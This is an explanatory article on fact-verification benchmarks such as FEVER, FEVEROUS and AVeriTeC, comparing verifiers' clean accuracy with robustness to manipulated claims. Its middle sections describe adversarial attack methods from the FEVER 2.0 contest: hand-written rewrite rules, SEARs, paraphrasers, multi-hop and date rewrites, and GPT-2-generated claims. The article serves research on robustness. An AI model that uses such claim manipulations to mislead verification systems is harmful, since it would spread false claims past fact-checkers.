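# Fact verification accuracy and robustness to manipulated claims

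## What fact verification benchmarks measure and what robustness to a manipulated claim means

Fact verification is the task of deciding whether a body of text supports or refutes a claim. Researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, build programs for this task because false statements spread faster than people can check them. A claim is a single sentence that may be true or false. The evidence is the text a system checks the claim against, and the verifier is the model that takes both as input and returns a verdict.

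Fact verifiers are usually judged by accuracy, the share of correct verdicts on a fixed set of test claims. Accuracy on such a set does not establish robustness, which is whether the verifier still gives correct verdicts when someone rewords a claim, negates it, makes it vaguer or changes a number in it to cause an error. Accuracy would be a useful proxy for robustness because it is easy to measure, while claims can be manipulated in endless ways. Whether it predicts robustness is an empirical question, complicated because each term covers several measurements that can disagree.

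### The FEVER task and its two scores

Most experiments on this question start from *FEVER* (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) of 185,445 short claims to be checked against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. A system receives a claim without context and must label it SUPPORTED, REFUTED or NOT ENOUGH INFO, the last for claims that nothing in Wikipedia settles. Thorne and colleagues deliberately avoided the labels "true" and "false" because they did not regard Wikipedia as the only source worth consulting.

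A system checks a claim in two stages. It first searches Wikipedia for evidence, usually by picking a handful of pages and then a few sentences from them. It then compares the claim with those sentences and gives a verdict. Researchers call this comparison natural language inference, which means deciding whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first FEVER system took the five pages and five sentences closest to the claim in vocabulary. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports on a competition with 23 teams, in which most entries still had this two-stage structure.

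Annotators wrote the claims, each about a single fact, from random sentences in about 50,000 popular pages. They then altered their own claims in six ways. For "Barack Obama toured the UK", the guidelines give a rephrasing (he visited some places in the United Kingdom), a negation (he has never been there), a similar substitute (he visited France), a dissimilar one (he attended a dinner), a more specific version (a state visit to London) and a more general one (a visit to some EU country). In a separate round, annotators labelled each claim and marked the sentences that justified the label, without knowing which sentence the claim came from.

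This procedure produces short claims, with an average of 9.4 tokens (words and punctuation marks). Most annotators struggled to write a negation that went beyond adding "not", and the researchers changed the interface to discourage such simple negations. Habits like this can create a shortcut, a pattern that lets a model predict the verdict without comparing the claim with the evidence. Annotators also flagged 6.63% of claims as too vague or ambiguous, and the researchers excluded them. Ordinary FEVER accuracy therefore already covers rewording and negation, at least in the forms that paid annotators tend to produce, but largely leaves out vagueness.

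Two scores are in use. Label accuracy counts every correct label. The FEVER score also demands the right evidence. Thorne and Vlachos (2019), in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, write both out formally. Let *y* be the correct label of a claim, *ŷ* the predicted label, **E** the collection of evidence sets that annotators accepted and *Ê* the set of sentences that the system returned. Over *N* claims, in slightly condensed notation:

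$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_i = y_i\right]$$

$$\text{FEVER score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat y_i = y_i \;\wedge\; \left(y_i = \text{NEI} \;\vee\; \exists E \in \mathbf{E}_i : E \subseteq \hat E_i\right)\right]$$

To receive credit for a claim, a system must predict the correct label and, unless that label is NOT ENOUGH INFO (NEI), return at least one accepted evidence set in full. The claim "Lily James has been on TV" has two such sets. One is a single sentence about her role in the series *Just William*. The other pairs a sentence that places her in *Downton Abbey* with a sentence that describes *Downton Abbey* as a television drama. A system that returns only one sentence of the pair, without the *Just William* sentence, receives no credit.

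Label accuracy and FEVER score can differ widely. The original FEVER system reached 50.91% label accuracy and a FEVER score of 31.87%. In the 2018 competition, the winning entry had 68.21% label accuracy and a FEVER score of 64.21%, while another entry ranked seventh by label accuracy (57.32%) but twenty-second by FEVER score (22.89%). A system that answers NOT ENOUGH INFO to every claim gets 33.33% on both, because the test set has equal numbers of each label and NOT ENOUGH INFO requires no evidence.

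Neither score is ideal for questions about manipulation, because a wrong answer may come from the search or from the verdict. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, found that accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points when they replaced retrieved text with gold evidence, which is the evidence annotators chose as correct. A system can still give the wrong verdict when it has good evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, describe a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search returned the sentence that refutes the claim, and the model's written reasoning concluded that it was refuted. But the model's verdict field read "supported", which an automatic consistency check then changed to "not enough information".

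A manipulated claim can cause errors in either evidence retrieval or verification. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), cites an experiment in which rewording FEVER claims conversationally cut one search tool's recall (the share of the relevant pages it found) from 90% to 72.2%. To test the verifier alone, experimenters therefore give it gold evidence. On FEVER, this does not completely isolate the verifier, because NOT ENOUGH INFO claims have no gold evidence and experimenters must supply substitutes. One model in the original FEVER paper scored 80.82% with substitute sentences from the most closely related page and 88.00% with sentences picked at random.

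### One claim and two rewrites

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, give an example that shows what a manipulation does. The FEVER claim is "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". The evidence is a sentence from Wikipedia which describes *Bullitt* as a 1968 American action thriller, names Peter Yates as its director and names D'Antoni as its producer. The correct label is REFUTED. (Strictly, a film can have two directors. FEVER's guidelines let a sentence refute a claim by naming someone else where only one answer is possible, and the annotators evidently read this sentence that way.)

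The first rewrite, "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", asserts the same thing in a different order, so the label remains REFUTED and the edit is label-preserving. The same evidence supports the second rewrite, "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", so the label changes to SUPPORTED and the edit is label-flipping. Both rewrites use the original evidence, so nobody has to find or annotate new evidence.

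A verifier that only counts shared words would tend to answer SUPPORTED for all three sentences, since "directed by" and "D'Antoni" appear in both claim and evidence. It would get the negated claim right, but only because of this overlap. A verifier that understands the original claim but ignores "not" would answer REFUTED every time and get two of the three right. This second verifier would get full marks on a test made up only of label-preserving edits, but would score lower than the first on a test made up only of negations.

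### Kinds of manipulation

A claim manipulation is any deliberate change to a claim that is meant to cause a wrong verdict. The table lists the main kinds. The rewording and negation examples come from Thorne and colleagues, the riots example is from FEVER itself, and the rest are invented.

| Kind | Example | Correct verdict | Semantic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character noise | "Bulllitt is a m0vie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" | Still REFUTED | No |
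| Rewording | "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt" | Still REFUTED | Yes |
| Negation | "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni" | SUPPORTED | Yes |
| Changed quantity | "Bullitt is a 1986 film", in place of "a 1968 film" | REFUTED, before the change SUPPORTED | Yes |
| Vagueness | "Phillip D'Antoni was behind Bullitt" | Open to dispute | Yes |
| Several pieces of evidence | "The Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA" | SUPPORTED, but only from two pages together | Yes |

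A manipulation counts as semantic if the verifier can handle it only by working out what the sentence means. This includes rewording, which keeps the meaning, as well as negation and changed quantities, which alter it. Character noise is not semantic, because correcting the spelling restores the original claim. Thorne and colleagues exclude typing errors from their tests altogether because they do not consider a misspelt claim a correct FEVER item.

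This way of sorting attacks differs from the one in the survey by Liu and colleagues, which groups them by the size of the edit. Of the 38 claim attacks the survey counts, 22 change characters or words and 16 generate whole sentences. The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect on meaning. Swapping two digits in "1968" reverses the verdict, while a complete paraphrase may not change it.

The kind of edit does not determine the new label. If someone won five Academy Awards, the claim that they won three is still true under FEVER's guidelines, so changing a number may leave a claim SUPPORTED. Vague claims are even harder to label. D'Antoni produced *Bullitt*, but two careful annotators could disagree about whether he was "behind" it, so a verifier that gives either answer has not obviously made a mistake. For this reason, the guidelines required annotators to flag claims with words such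 as "many", "several" or "rarely". An attack on a verifier is valid only if the label assigned to the new claim is correct, which is easiest to ensure for negation and hardest for vague wording.

In FEVER, 16.82% of claims require more than one sentence of evidence, and 12.15% draw on evidence from more than one page. An attacker can make a claim require more evidence by replacing a name with a description, such as replacing "Los Angeles County" with "the most populous county in the USA".

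### Newer datasets

Few FEVER claims depend on figures and none come from real disputes, and later experiments use three datasets that fill these gaps. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) contains 87,026 claims written by annotators, with evidence from Wikipedia's tables as well as its sentences. Its claims are longer than FEVER's, averaging 25.3 tokens, and only about 5% are labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. It also uses a different labelling rule. Given a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer, FEVER labels the claim "Shakira is Canadian" NOT ENOUGH INFO, since she might hold two citizenships, while FEVEROUS labels it REFUTED, since the claim would mislead a reader. *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,514 claims about quantities and dates, collected from professional fact-checkers, with web pages as evidence. The claims are labelled True, False or Conflicting,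 and 57.93% are False. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations and records the evidence as questions with answers from the web. It has four labels, the fourth for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. Its official score resembles FEVER's. A correct verdict counts only if the evidence scores above a set threshold, according to *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (2025).

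The Shakira case shows that part of a model's drop in score from one dataset to another may come from a change in rules, so such drops should be interpreted cautiously. A change in subject may also contribute. Usmanova and colleagues use "robustness" for stability across subject areas. In their test, the best system on biomedical claims fell from 0.70 to 0.31 on social media posts about climate (in macro-F1, a score that weights every label equally), although nobody had tampered with those claims. Robustness to manipulation is a separate property, defined as accuracy on claims that someone has deliberately changed, and it means little unless the kind of change is specified.

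### Fine-tuning and prompting

Fine-tuning is one of two common ways to turn a language model into a verifier. A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, a phase called pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on examples of the task itself. Each example contains a claim, its evidence and the correct label, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make that label more likely. Clean fine-tuning uses only the dataset's original claims, while adversarial fine-tuning also includes manipulated claims with their correct labels.

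Prompting leaves the network unchanged. The user gives the model an instruction, the claim and the evidence, and the model replies in text. A zero-shot prompt contains no worked examples, and a few-shot prompt contains a few. In 2024, V and colleagues found that small models fine-tuned on numerical claims beat GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much larger OpenAI model, with either kind of prompt. Far stronger models have appeared since, so the result is better evidence of the value of task-specific training at the time than of what prompting can achieve now.

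The difference affects how to interpret a high score. A fine-tuned verifier can learn any regularity in its training claims, including accidental ones, and score well on test claims produced in the same way. Researchers call the result in-distribution accuracy. A prompted model has not been fine-tuned on those claims, but it can be right without consulting the evidence in other ways. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at 53.2% on AVeriTeC's development claims with no evidence, against 75.2% for HerO, a system that retrieves evidence before it judges. GPT-4o presumably got some of these claims right from memory, and it may have got others right only because it leans towards "refuted", which is often the correct label because fact-checkers mostly pick false claims.

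### Accuracy under attack and the size of the drop

Suppose two verifiers judge the same 100 claims before and after manipulation. These figures are invented:

| | Correct before | Correct after | Drop | Correct before, wrong after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 90 | 70 | 20 points | 22 | 22/90 = 24.4% |
| Verifier B | 70 | 60 | 10 points | 14 | 14/70 = 20.0% |

A is more robust when measured by accuracy under attack, with 70 correct verdicts to B's 60, but B is more robust when measured by the drop from clean accuracy, which is half as large as A's. The attack success rate, the share of initially correct verdicts that the manipulation turns wrong, also favours B, though much less strongly. It also differs from the drop in ignoring wrong verdicts that the manipulation turns right, of which A had two and B had four.

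The pattern is real enough. In the rule-based tests by Thorne and colleagues, a simple baseline went from 46.49% to 37.44% label accuracy and a much better system from 75.58% to 57.26%. The better system lost twice as many points and was still almost 20 points ahead. A small drop can simply mean that a verifier had little to lose: with three equally common labels, guessing gives about 33% before an attack and about 33% after it. For someone who has to rely on the verdicts, accuracy under attack seems the more useful figure, and the drop is better kept for asking how much of a verifier's clean accuracy depended on the familiar form of the claims. (The same researchers also propose scores for attacks and for systems, potency and resilience, that discount badly formed claims.)

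Comparisons between studies are less reliable than comparisons within one. Liu and colleagues note that the field has no common framework of models, measures and limits on how far an attacker may alter a claim. If one paper reports an attack success rate of 30% and another reports 50%, the difference may come from the attacks rather than the verifiers.

### Three questions about transfer

Asking whether accuracy transfers to robustness can mean asking whether more accurate systems are also more robust. Researchers test this by ranking a range of verifiers on clean claims and again on manipulated ones, then comparing the two rankings. The comparison helps people choose among finished systems, but it does little to explain the result, because the systems differ in architecture, size, pretraining and search method all at once.

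It can also mean that a single system becomes more robust as its accuracy rises, for instance with more training data. Thorne and colleagues plotted clean accuracy against the number of FEVER training claims and found that it rose with diminishing returns. A second curve for manipulated claims would show whether robustness rises too. The two curves could well diverge. Early in training, a verifier may learn to match names and actions, which helps on both kinds of claim. Later, it may gain its last few points of accuracy by learning the annotators' phrasing, which helps only on the clean ones.

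A developer usually wants to know how a particular training change, such as adding rewritten claims to the training set, affects in-distribution accuracy and robustness. To test this, the developer trains the same model with and without the change, keeping the amount of data equal where possible, and measures both scores each time. If both scores rise, the gain has transferred. The change may instead raise only one score, or raise one while lowering the other.

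A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the others. Networks with more pretraining might beat smaller ones on both clean and manipulated claims, so that accuracy and robustness rise together across systems. Yet further fine-tuning any one of these networks on clean claims might improve only its FEVER accuracy. Only comparing the same network with and without that fine-tuning would show this.

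## FEVER systems ranked by accuracy and by resilience

*Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (Thorne et al., 2019) was the first direct test of whether more accurate verifiers are also more robust. Later that year, the same researchers ran a public contest that repeated the test with more systems and more kinds of attack. Newer models have long since replaced all of these verifiers. By October 2019, *BERT for Evidence Retrieval and Claim Verification* already listed a different system, DREAM, as having the best FEVER score. The results still matter here because they compare verifiers from separate teams on the same manipulated claims, so the verifiers can be ranked.

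### Potency and resilience

Automatic methods for manipulating claims make mistakes. If a program accidentally makes a SUPPORTED claim false but keeps the old label, a verifier that correctly answers REFUTED will be marked wrong. Such errors alone can make a careless attack look effective.

Thorne and colleagues therefore checked about 100 claims from each attack by hand. They counted a claim as correct if it was grammatical, had the right label and met FEVER's guidelines. The share of correct claims, *c*, enters both of their scores, potency for an attack *a* and resilience for a system *s*:

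$$\text{Potency}(a) = c_a \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\left(1 - f(\hat Y_{s,a}, Y_a)\right)$$

$$\text{Resilience}(s) = \frac{\sum_{a \in A} c_a \, f(\hat Y_{s,a}, Y_a)}{\sum_{a \in A} c_a}$$

*S* is the set of systems, *A* the set of attacks, *Y* the labels assigned to the manipulated claims and *Ŷ* a system's predictions. The function *f* gives a score between 0 and 1, in practice the FEVER score. An attack's potency is the average shortfall from a perfect score across all systems, multiplied by the share of its claims that are correct. A system's resilience is its average score across all attacks, weighted so that attacks with many faulty claims count for less.

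In potency, the weight stops an attacker from profiting from nonsense. In resilience, it limits how much a system suffers for failing on nonsense. It is a blunt correction, because it discounts a whole attack and leaves the faulty claims in the score. (Later validity measures judge each rewritten claim separately.)

### Three ways to rewrite a claim

The researchers wrote 61 rules by hand after looking for the most common sentence patterns in FEVER's training claims, such as "X is a Y" and "X was directed by Y". Each rule moves the parts of a matching claim into a new template. Nineteen rules keep the meaning ("Y is the director of X"), 19 add a simple negation ("X was not a Y") and 23 combine negation with rewording ("There is a movie called X which wasn't directed by Y"). The rules produced 21,348 new claims from 9,999 existing ones. Most were sound, but the rules sometimes matched unforeseen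 sentences, turning "Chinatown's producer is a Gemini" into "There is a Gemini called Chinatown's producer".

The second method, Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules (SEARs), was developed earlier by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. It looks for paraphrases that change a model's prediction and turns them into general rules, such as replacing "movie" with "film". Thorne and colleagues derived one set of rules from the 2018 FEVER winner's predictions on 9,999 claims, which took over two months of computing, and another from its predictions on 1,000 claims, which took about a day. They took a third set from a study of film reviews. All three sets often replaced "a" with "the" or deleted words like "only", which can change a claim's meaning.

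The third method paraphrased sentences by replacing nouns and adjectives with related words from WordNet, a lexical database, then translating the result into another language and back. It often picked the wrong sense of a word. It also replaced some names with pronouns, which FEVER forbids because a system cannot look up a pronoun.

| Attack | Average error | Correct claims | Potency |
|---|---|---|---|
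| Hand-written rules | 63.16% | 89.5% | 56.53% |
| None (unmodified claims) | 44.79% | 97.0% | 43.46% |
| SEARs, from 9,999 claims | 57.84% | 62.5% | 36.15% |
| SEARs, from 1,000 claims | 53.90% | 55.0% | 29.65% |
| SEARs, from film reviews | 47.36% | 50.0% | 23.68% |
| Paraphraser | 65.64% | 34.0% | 22.32% |

The paraphraser caused the most apparent errors but has the lowest potency, lower even than that of unmodified claims, because only about a third of its claims were usable. The average error is therefore more informative about how many errors an attack adds, which potency does not measure. The hand-written rules raised the average error by 18 points over unmodified claims, and the film-review rules raised it by less than 3.

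### Six systems under attack

Thorne and colleagues tested the four best systems of the 2018 FEVER competition, which their paper calls NSMN (from the team UNC), HexaF (UCL), Enhanced ESIM (Athene) and Transformer (Papelo). They also tested two baselines that search by shared vocabulary and reach a verdict with an older neural network, either ESIM or decomposable attention (DA).

| System | FEVER score | Rank | Resilience | Rank |
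|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNC | 63.98% | 1 | 51.09% | 2 |
| UCL | 62.34% | 2 | 50.06% | 3 |
| Athene | 61.32% | 3 | 43.98% | 4 |
| Papelo | 57.04% | 4 | 58.66% | 1 |
| Baseline with ESIM | 36.87% | 5 | 26.86% | 5 |
| Baseline with DA | 27.71% | 6 | 22.28% | 6 |

Papelo moves from fourth place to first, and the other five keep their order. The researchers concluded that resilience closely tracks the original FEVER score, except for Papelo, and that the 2018 competition had adequately tested how well systems generalise.

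The choice of attacks affects these figures. The three sets of SEARs count as three separate attacks, so they make up about 58% of the weight in every resilience score, compared with 31% for the hand-written rules. Two of the three sets also specifically targeted UNC's model. UNC scored below UCL on those two sets and above it on the other three attacks, so its one-point lead in resilience would probably have been larger if none of the attacks had targeted a particular model.

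The hand-written rules show the drop in accuracy most clearly because most of the claims they produced were correct. The next table compares label accuracy on the original claims that matched a rule with accuracy on their rewritten versions.

| System | Original | Rewritten | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA with gold evidence | 82.38% | 62.56% | −19.82 |
| ESIM with gold evidence | 83.58% | 60.66% | −22.92 |
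| Papelo | 75.58% | 57.26% | −18.32 |
| UCL | 74.67% | 51.35% | −23.32 |
| UNC | 70.27% | 50.35% | −19.92 |
| Athene | 67.56% | 36.84% | −30.72 |
| Baseline with ESIM | 49.75% | 37.34% | −12.41 |
| Baseline with DA | 46.49% | 37.44% | −9.05 |

The two baseline networks were tested both with gold evidence and with their own search. With gold evidence, they lost about 20 and 23 points, so much of the weakness is in the verdict step. With their own search, they lost only about half as much, because poor evidence had already made them misjudge many of the claims that they would otherwise have got wrong after rewriting. The search stage was less affected in most systems. For UNC, UCL and Athene, the share of needed evidence they found fell by about 5 or 6 points, since the rules mostly reorder words and add common ones, which has little effect on a keyword search. Papelo's share fell by 21 points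 because it also uses its verdict network to pick sentences.

### The FEVER 2.0 contest

Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) describe the contest in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*. In its three phases, builders submitted verifiers, breakers wrote claims to defeat them, and fixers tried to repair the verifiers. Eight systems took part: the four from 2018, one baseline and three newcomers (DOMLIN, CUNLP and GPLSI). DOMLIN and CUNLP used BERT, a network Google had pretrained on a large body of text.

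Each breaker could submit up to 1,000 claims, divided equally among the three labels. Breakers could also test batches of 50 claims on the hosted systems twice a day, which let them keep whatever worked against these particular verifiers. The organisers checked every claim for correctness, gave half to the fixers and kept the other half as a hidden test set. They also entered their own rule-based attack as a baseline.

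Every system's score fell sharply on the manipulated claims. The last column of the table gives the squared difference between each system's two ranks, which is used to calculate the rank correlation below.

| System | FEVER score | Rank | Resilience | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMLIN | 68.46% | 1 | 35.82% | 3 | 4 |
| CUNLP | 67.08% | 2 | 32.92% | 4 | 4 |
| UNC | 64.21% | 3 | 30.47% | 5 | 4 |
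| UCL | 62.52% | 4 | 35.83% | 2 | 4 |
| Athene | 61.58% | 5 | 25.35% | 6 | 1 |
| GPLSI | 58.07% | 6 | 19.63% | 7 | 1 |
| Papelo | 57.36% | 7 | 37.31% | 1 | 36 |
| Baseline | 27.45% | 8 | 11.06% | 8 | 0 |

The attacks were more varied than in the earlier study. CUNLP, a team from Columbia University that also built one of the systems, wrote "multi-hop" claims, which require facts from more than one page to check, such as "Goosebumps was directed by Rob Letterman the person who co-wrote Shark Tale". It also rewrote dates, changing "in 2001" to "4 years before 2005". TMLab, a Samsung team, won the breaking phase. In *TMLab*, Niewiński, Pszona and Janicka (2019) fed text from two linked Wikipedia articles to a modified version of the language model GPT-2, causing it to mix facts from both. Only 4.3% of its output was true and well formed, so the team wrote many SUPPORTED claims by hand.

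A third team, NbAuzDrLqg, generated claims that compare areas. In *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg*, Kim and Allan give the example claim that Nerva in Spain is larger than the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. To refute it, a system must find that Nerva lies in the province of Huelva and that the whole province is smaller than Madhya Pradesh. This evidence is hard to find because the claim doesn't mention Huelva.

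The organisers published average scores over the eight systems for each type of attack, counting only correct claims:

| Attack | Team | Claims | FEVER score | Label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop | CUNLP | 130 | 31.54% | 51.64% |
| Rewritten dates | CUNLP | 94 | 27.53% | 34.18% |
| Replaced words | CUNLP | 71 | 28.87% | 29.08% |
| Two claims joined | CUNLP | 50 | 38.25% | 42.50% |
| Multi-hop with dates | CUNLP | 24 | 8.33% | 24.48% |
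| Added phrases | CUNLP | 20 | 55.63% | 55.63% |
| Comparisons of area | NbAuzDrLqg | 38 | 0.00% | 16.12% |
| Ordinary NOT ENOUGH INFO claims | NbAuzDrLqg | 18 | 76.39% | 76.39% |
| Generated text | TMLab | 44 | 38.07% | 40.63% |
| Paraphrase | TMLab | 9 | 0.00% | 43.06% |

The two zeros are less serious than they look. Systems often labelled the paraphrases correctly, but none ever found the right evidence as well. There were also only nine paraphrases, so a single claim moves one system's score by 11 points, and the label accuracy of 43.06% means 31 correct verdicts out of 72. The results for multi-hop claims with dates and for added phrases each rest on little more than 20 claims. Differences between the larger groups, such as rewritten dates and multi-hop claims, are more reliable.

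Small sets of claims can also influence the main ranking. *DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020), the CUNLP team's full paper, counts 501 claims from CUNLP, 498 from the organisers, 102 from NbAuzDrLqg and 79 from TMLab in the hidden test. The published formula weights each attack by its correctness and ignores its size, so TMLab's claims would carry 27% of the weight in each resilience score, although they make up less than 7% of the test.

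Some attacks were hard to label correctly. NbAuzDrLqg based a few claims on Wikipedia sentences that describe something as unclear. One claim was that Arnold Droz-Farny proved a theorem in 1899, but Wikipedia says only that he stated it then and may not have had a proof. The team labelled these claims NOT ENOUGH INFO, and the organisers' annotators rejected 17 of the 20 they checked. TMLab's two linguists, working independently, agreed on only 58.5% of the generated claims.

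### How closely the rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation puts a number on the agreement between two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one reverses the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* systems and a difference *d* between each system's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Neither paper reports this figure. The correlations below are the present author's arithmetic from the published tables.

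Among the six systems in the first study, Papelo's accuracy and resilience ranks differ by 3, those of UNC, UCL and Athene differ by 1 each, and the baselines' ranks are the same on both scores. The squared differences add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 72/210 ≈ 0.66. Without Papelo, the other five systems rank in the same order on both scores, so ρ = 1.

For the eight FEVER 2.0 systems, the squared rank differences add up to 54, so ρ = 1 − 324/504 ≈ 0.36. Leaving out the baseline keeps the sum at 54 but reduces *n* to 7, so ρ = 1 − 324/336 ≈ 0.04. Leaving out Papelo instead changes the ranks and reduces the sum to 12, so ρ = 1 − 72/336 ≈ 0.79.

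Agreement between the accuracy and resilience rankings therefore ranges from almost none to strong, depending on whether one system is included. It also depends on the order of UCL and DOMLIN, whose resilience scores differ by 0.01 points. If they swapped places, the correlation for all eight systems would rise from 0.36 to 0.43.

Chance could easily produce such values. Two random orderings of six systems reach 0.66 or more about 9% of the time, and two random orderings of eight reach 0.36 or more roughly one time in five. The perfect agreement among the five systems left without Papelo is also less impressive than it seems. Two of them are baselines that trail the rest by more than 24 points on ordinary claims, so it is no surprise that they finish last. The other three would fall in matching order by chance one time in six. The contest entries are also not fully independent, because DOMLIN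 and GPLSI both reused parts of Athene's system.

The 2019 results support the rough conclusion that a verifier with very low accuracy on ordinary claims will also do poorly on manipulated ones. There are too few results to show whether a lead of 5 or 10 points on FEVER means a verifier is more robust.

### Why Papelo came first

Papelo's rise owes much to how it reaches a verdict. Other systems in the competition usually combined several retrieved sentences, but Papelo compares the claim with each sentence separately, as Malon (2019) explains in *Team Papelo*. If any sentence supports the claim, the verdict is SUPPORTED. If none supports it and at least one refutes it, the verdict is REFUTED. Otherwise, it is NOT ENOUGH INFO. Malon also excluded from the training data every claim with an evidence set of more than one sentence, and 93% of the remaining claim-sentence pairs were neutral. The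 resulting network predicts support or refutation only when its confidence is fairly high. In the 2018 competition, 92.18% of the evidence Papelo returned was correct, but it found complete evidence for only 50.02% of claims.

Unfamiliar wording lowers such a network's confidence, and Papelo then labels the claim NOT ENOUGH INFO. Thorne and Vlachos observed that it gave this label to most of the rewritten claims. This tendency helps its score, because a program that gave every claim this label would score 33.33% on a balanced test. If the claims in FEVER 2.0 were as balanced as the rules required, that program would have come fourth, ahead of CUNLP, UNC, Athene, GPLSI and the baseline.

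On negated claims, the same habit does harm. Thorne and Vlachos negated only SUPPORTED and REFUTED claims, so NOT ENOUGH INFO is never the right answer there. Their earlier version of the study, with 65 rules, gives label accuracy on rewritten claims for each kind of rule:

| System | Rewording | Simple negation | Negation with rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 58.61% | 42.87% | 30.02% |
| UCL | 56.75% | 56.63% | 49.96% |
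| UNC | 51.19% | 53.72% | 44.49% |
| Baseline with DA | 43.89% | 53.58% | 47.70% |
| Baseline with ESIM | 43.52% | 48.70% | 47.77% |
| Athene | 40.32% | 56.95% | 53.00% |

Papelo ranks first on reworded claims but last on each kind of negation, behind both baselines. Athene shows nearly the opposite pattern. It labels most rewritten claims SUPPORTED, which works badly on rewording but is right about half the time on negations. Which of the two systems counts as more robust therefore depends on the mix of labels in the test, and resilience partly measures how well a system's most frequent answer matches that mix. Even with gold evidence, the two baseline networks scored only 48.85% and 53.91% on the harder negations, about the same as guessing randomly between SUPPORTED and REFUTED.

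Contestants could exploit other systems' habits in the opposite direction. The Papelo team entered an attack consisting only of NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. The attack's published potency and correctness imply that the systems averaged about 29% on these claims. The organisers excluded the attack from the resilience scores because it broke the rule on balanced labels.

Papelo's rise has a second possible explanation, which the researchers do not discuss. Its FEVER score of about 57% comes from the hidden 2018 test, but the claims rewritten by the rules came from the public development data. On the original versions of those claims, Papelo scored 73.87%, more than any other system. Ranking the six systems by their scores on these original claims gives the same order as ranking them by resilience, so ρ = 1 with Papelo included.

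It is unclear why Papelo did so much better on the public claims. Malon reported only 58.44% on the development set. Training the released model on these claims would explain the difference, but Thorne and Vlachos say that only UCL's model had been trained on them. Papelo and UCL have the largest gaps between public and hidden claims. They are also the two systems that climbed in the contest ranking, where most of the manipulated claims again came from public ones, so some of their apparent resilience may come from familiarity with the originals.

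### The one repair

Only the CUNLP team entered the fixing phase. Its repaired system gained 1.72 points in FEVER score, from 67.08% to 68.80%, and 3.69 points in resilience, from 32.92% to 36.61%. These gains show the effect of changing a single system, which is much more relevant to a developer than a comparison of rival systems.

To repair the system, Hidey and colleagues changed three parts of it and trained on the original FEVER data rather than on manipulated claims. A new network ranked the candidate pages by their titles, so the search could follow a claim from one page to another. A joint model picked evidence sentences one at a time and predicted a verdict after each, whereas the old system had picked all its sentences first. Hand-written rules compared dates. Given the claim that Latvia was a Soviet republic "3 years after 2009", the rules compute 2012, compare it with 1991, the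 year the Soviet Union dissolved according to the evidence, and refute the claim.

To find out which part helped, the team removed them in turn and tested each version on the public half of the FEVER 2.0 claims. The differences between versions give each part's share of the gain, in points:

| Part | Label accuracy | Evidence found | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date rules | +2.99 | 0 | +1.45 |
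| Page ranking | +0.85 | +4.96 | +2.05 |
| Joint model and remaining changes | +0.25 | +0.76 | +3.66 |
| Total | +4.09 | +5.72 | +7.16 |

The new networks account for most of the gain in FEVER score, but they hardly improved label accuracy. Almost three quarters of the improvement in label accuracy came from the date rules, which involve no training. On claims with rewritten dates, accuracy rose from 30.99% to 53.52%, while the system found the same amount of evidence as before.

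CUNLP had an advantage because the team had written the date attack and 42% of the claims in the hidden test. Its gain in resilience is therefore weak evidence of how the system would handle attacks the team had not foreseen. Hidey and colleagues acknowledge that a system built in separate stages may need a new fix for each new attack. Their system still got only 3.33% of the multi-hop claims with dates right, the same as before, and its accuracy on claims with replaced words fell from 33.33% to 29.76%.

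The page ranking raised the share of ordinary multi-hop claims with complete evidence from 29.07% to 45.35%, but label accuracy fell from 55.81% to 33.72%. The FEVER score, which also requires complete evidence, barely changed (19.77% before, 17.44% after). The old system had therefore given the right label without complete evidence on 36% of these claims, and the repaired system did so on 16%. Most of the lost accuracy came from correct labels that the old system lacked the evidence to justify. Hidey and colleagues suspect that the model was learning a bias in the claims or labels rather than the relation between claim and evidence.

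## Models that judge a claim without reading the evidence

Removing the evidence is a direct way to look for the kind of bias that Hidey and colleagues suspected. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned BERT on only the claims and labels from FEVER. This model classified 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the winner of the 2018 competition, compared each claim with evidence and reached 69.7%.

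The eight-point gap probably understates how much evidence can help. NSMN's score is close to its label accuracy in the competition, so it seems to include errors from its search for evidence. Still, the model that never receives evidence, and so cannot be verifying anything, scored higher than the entry that ranked seventh by label accuracy in 2018.

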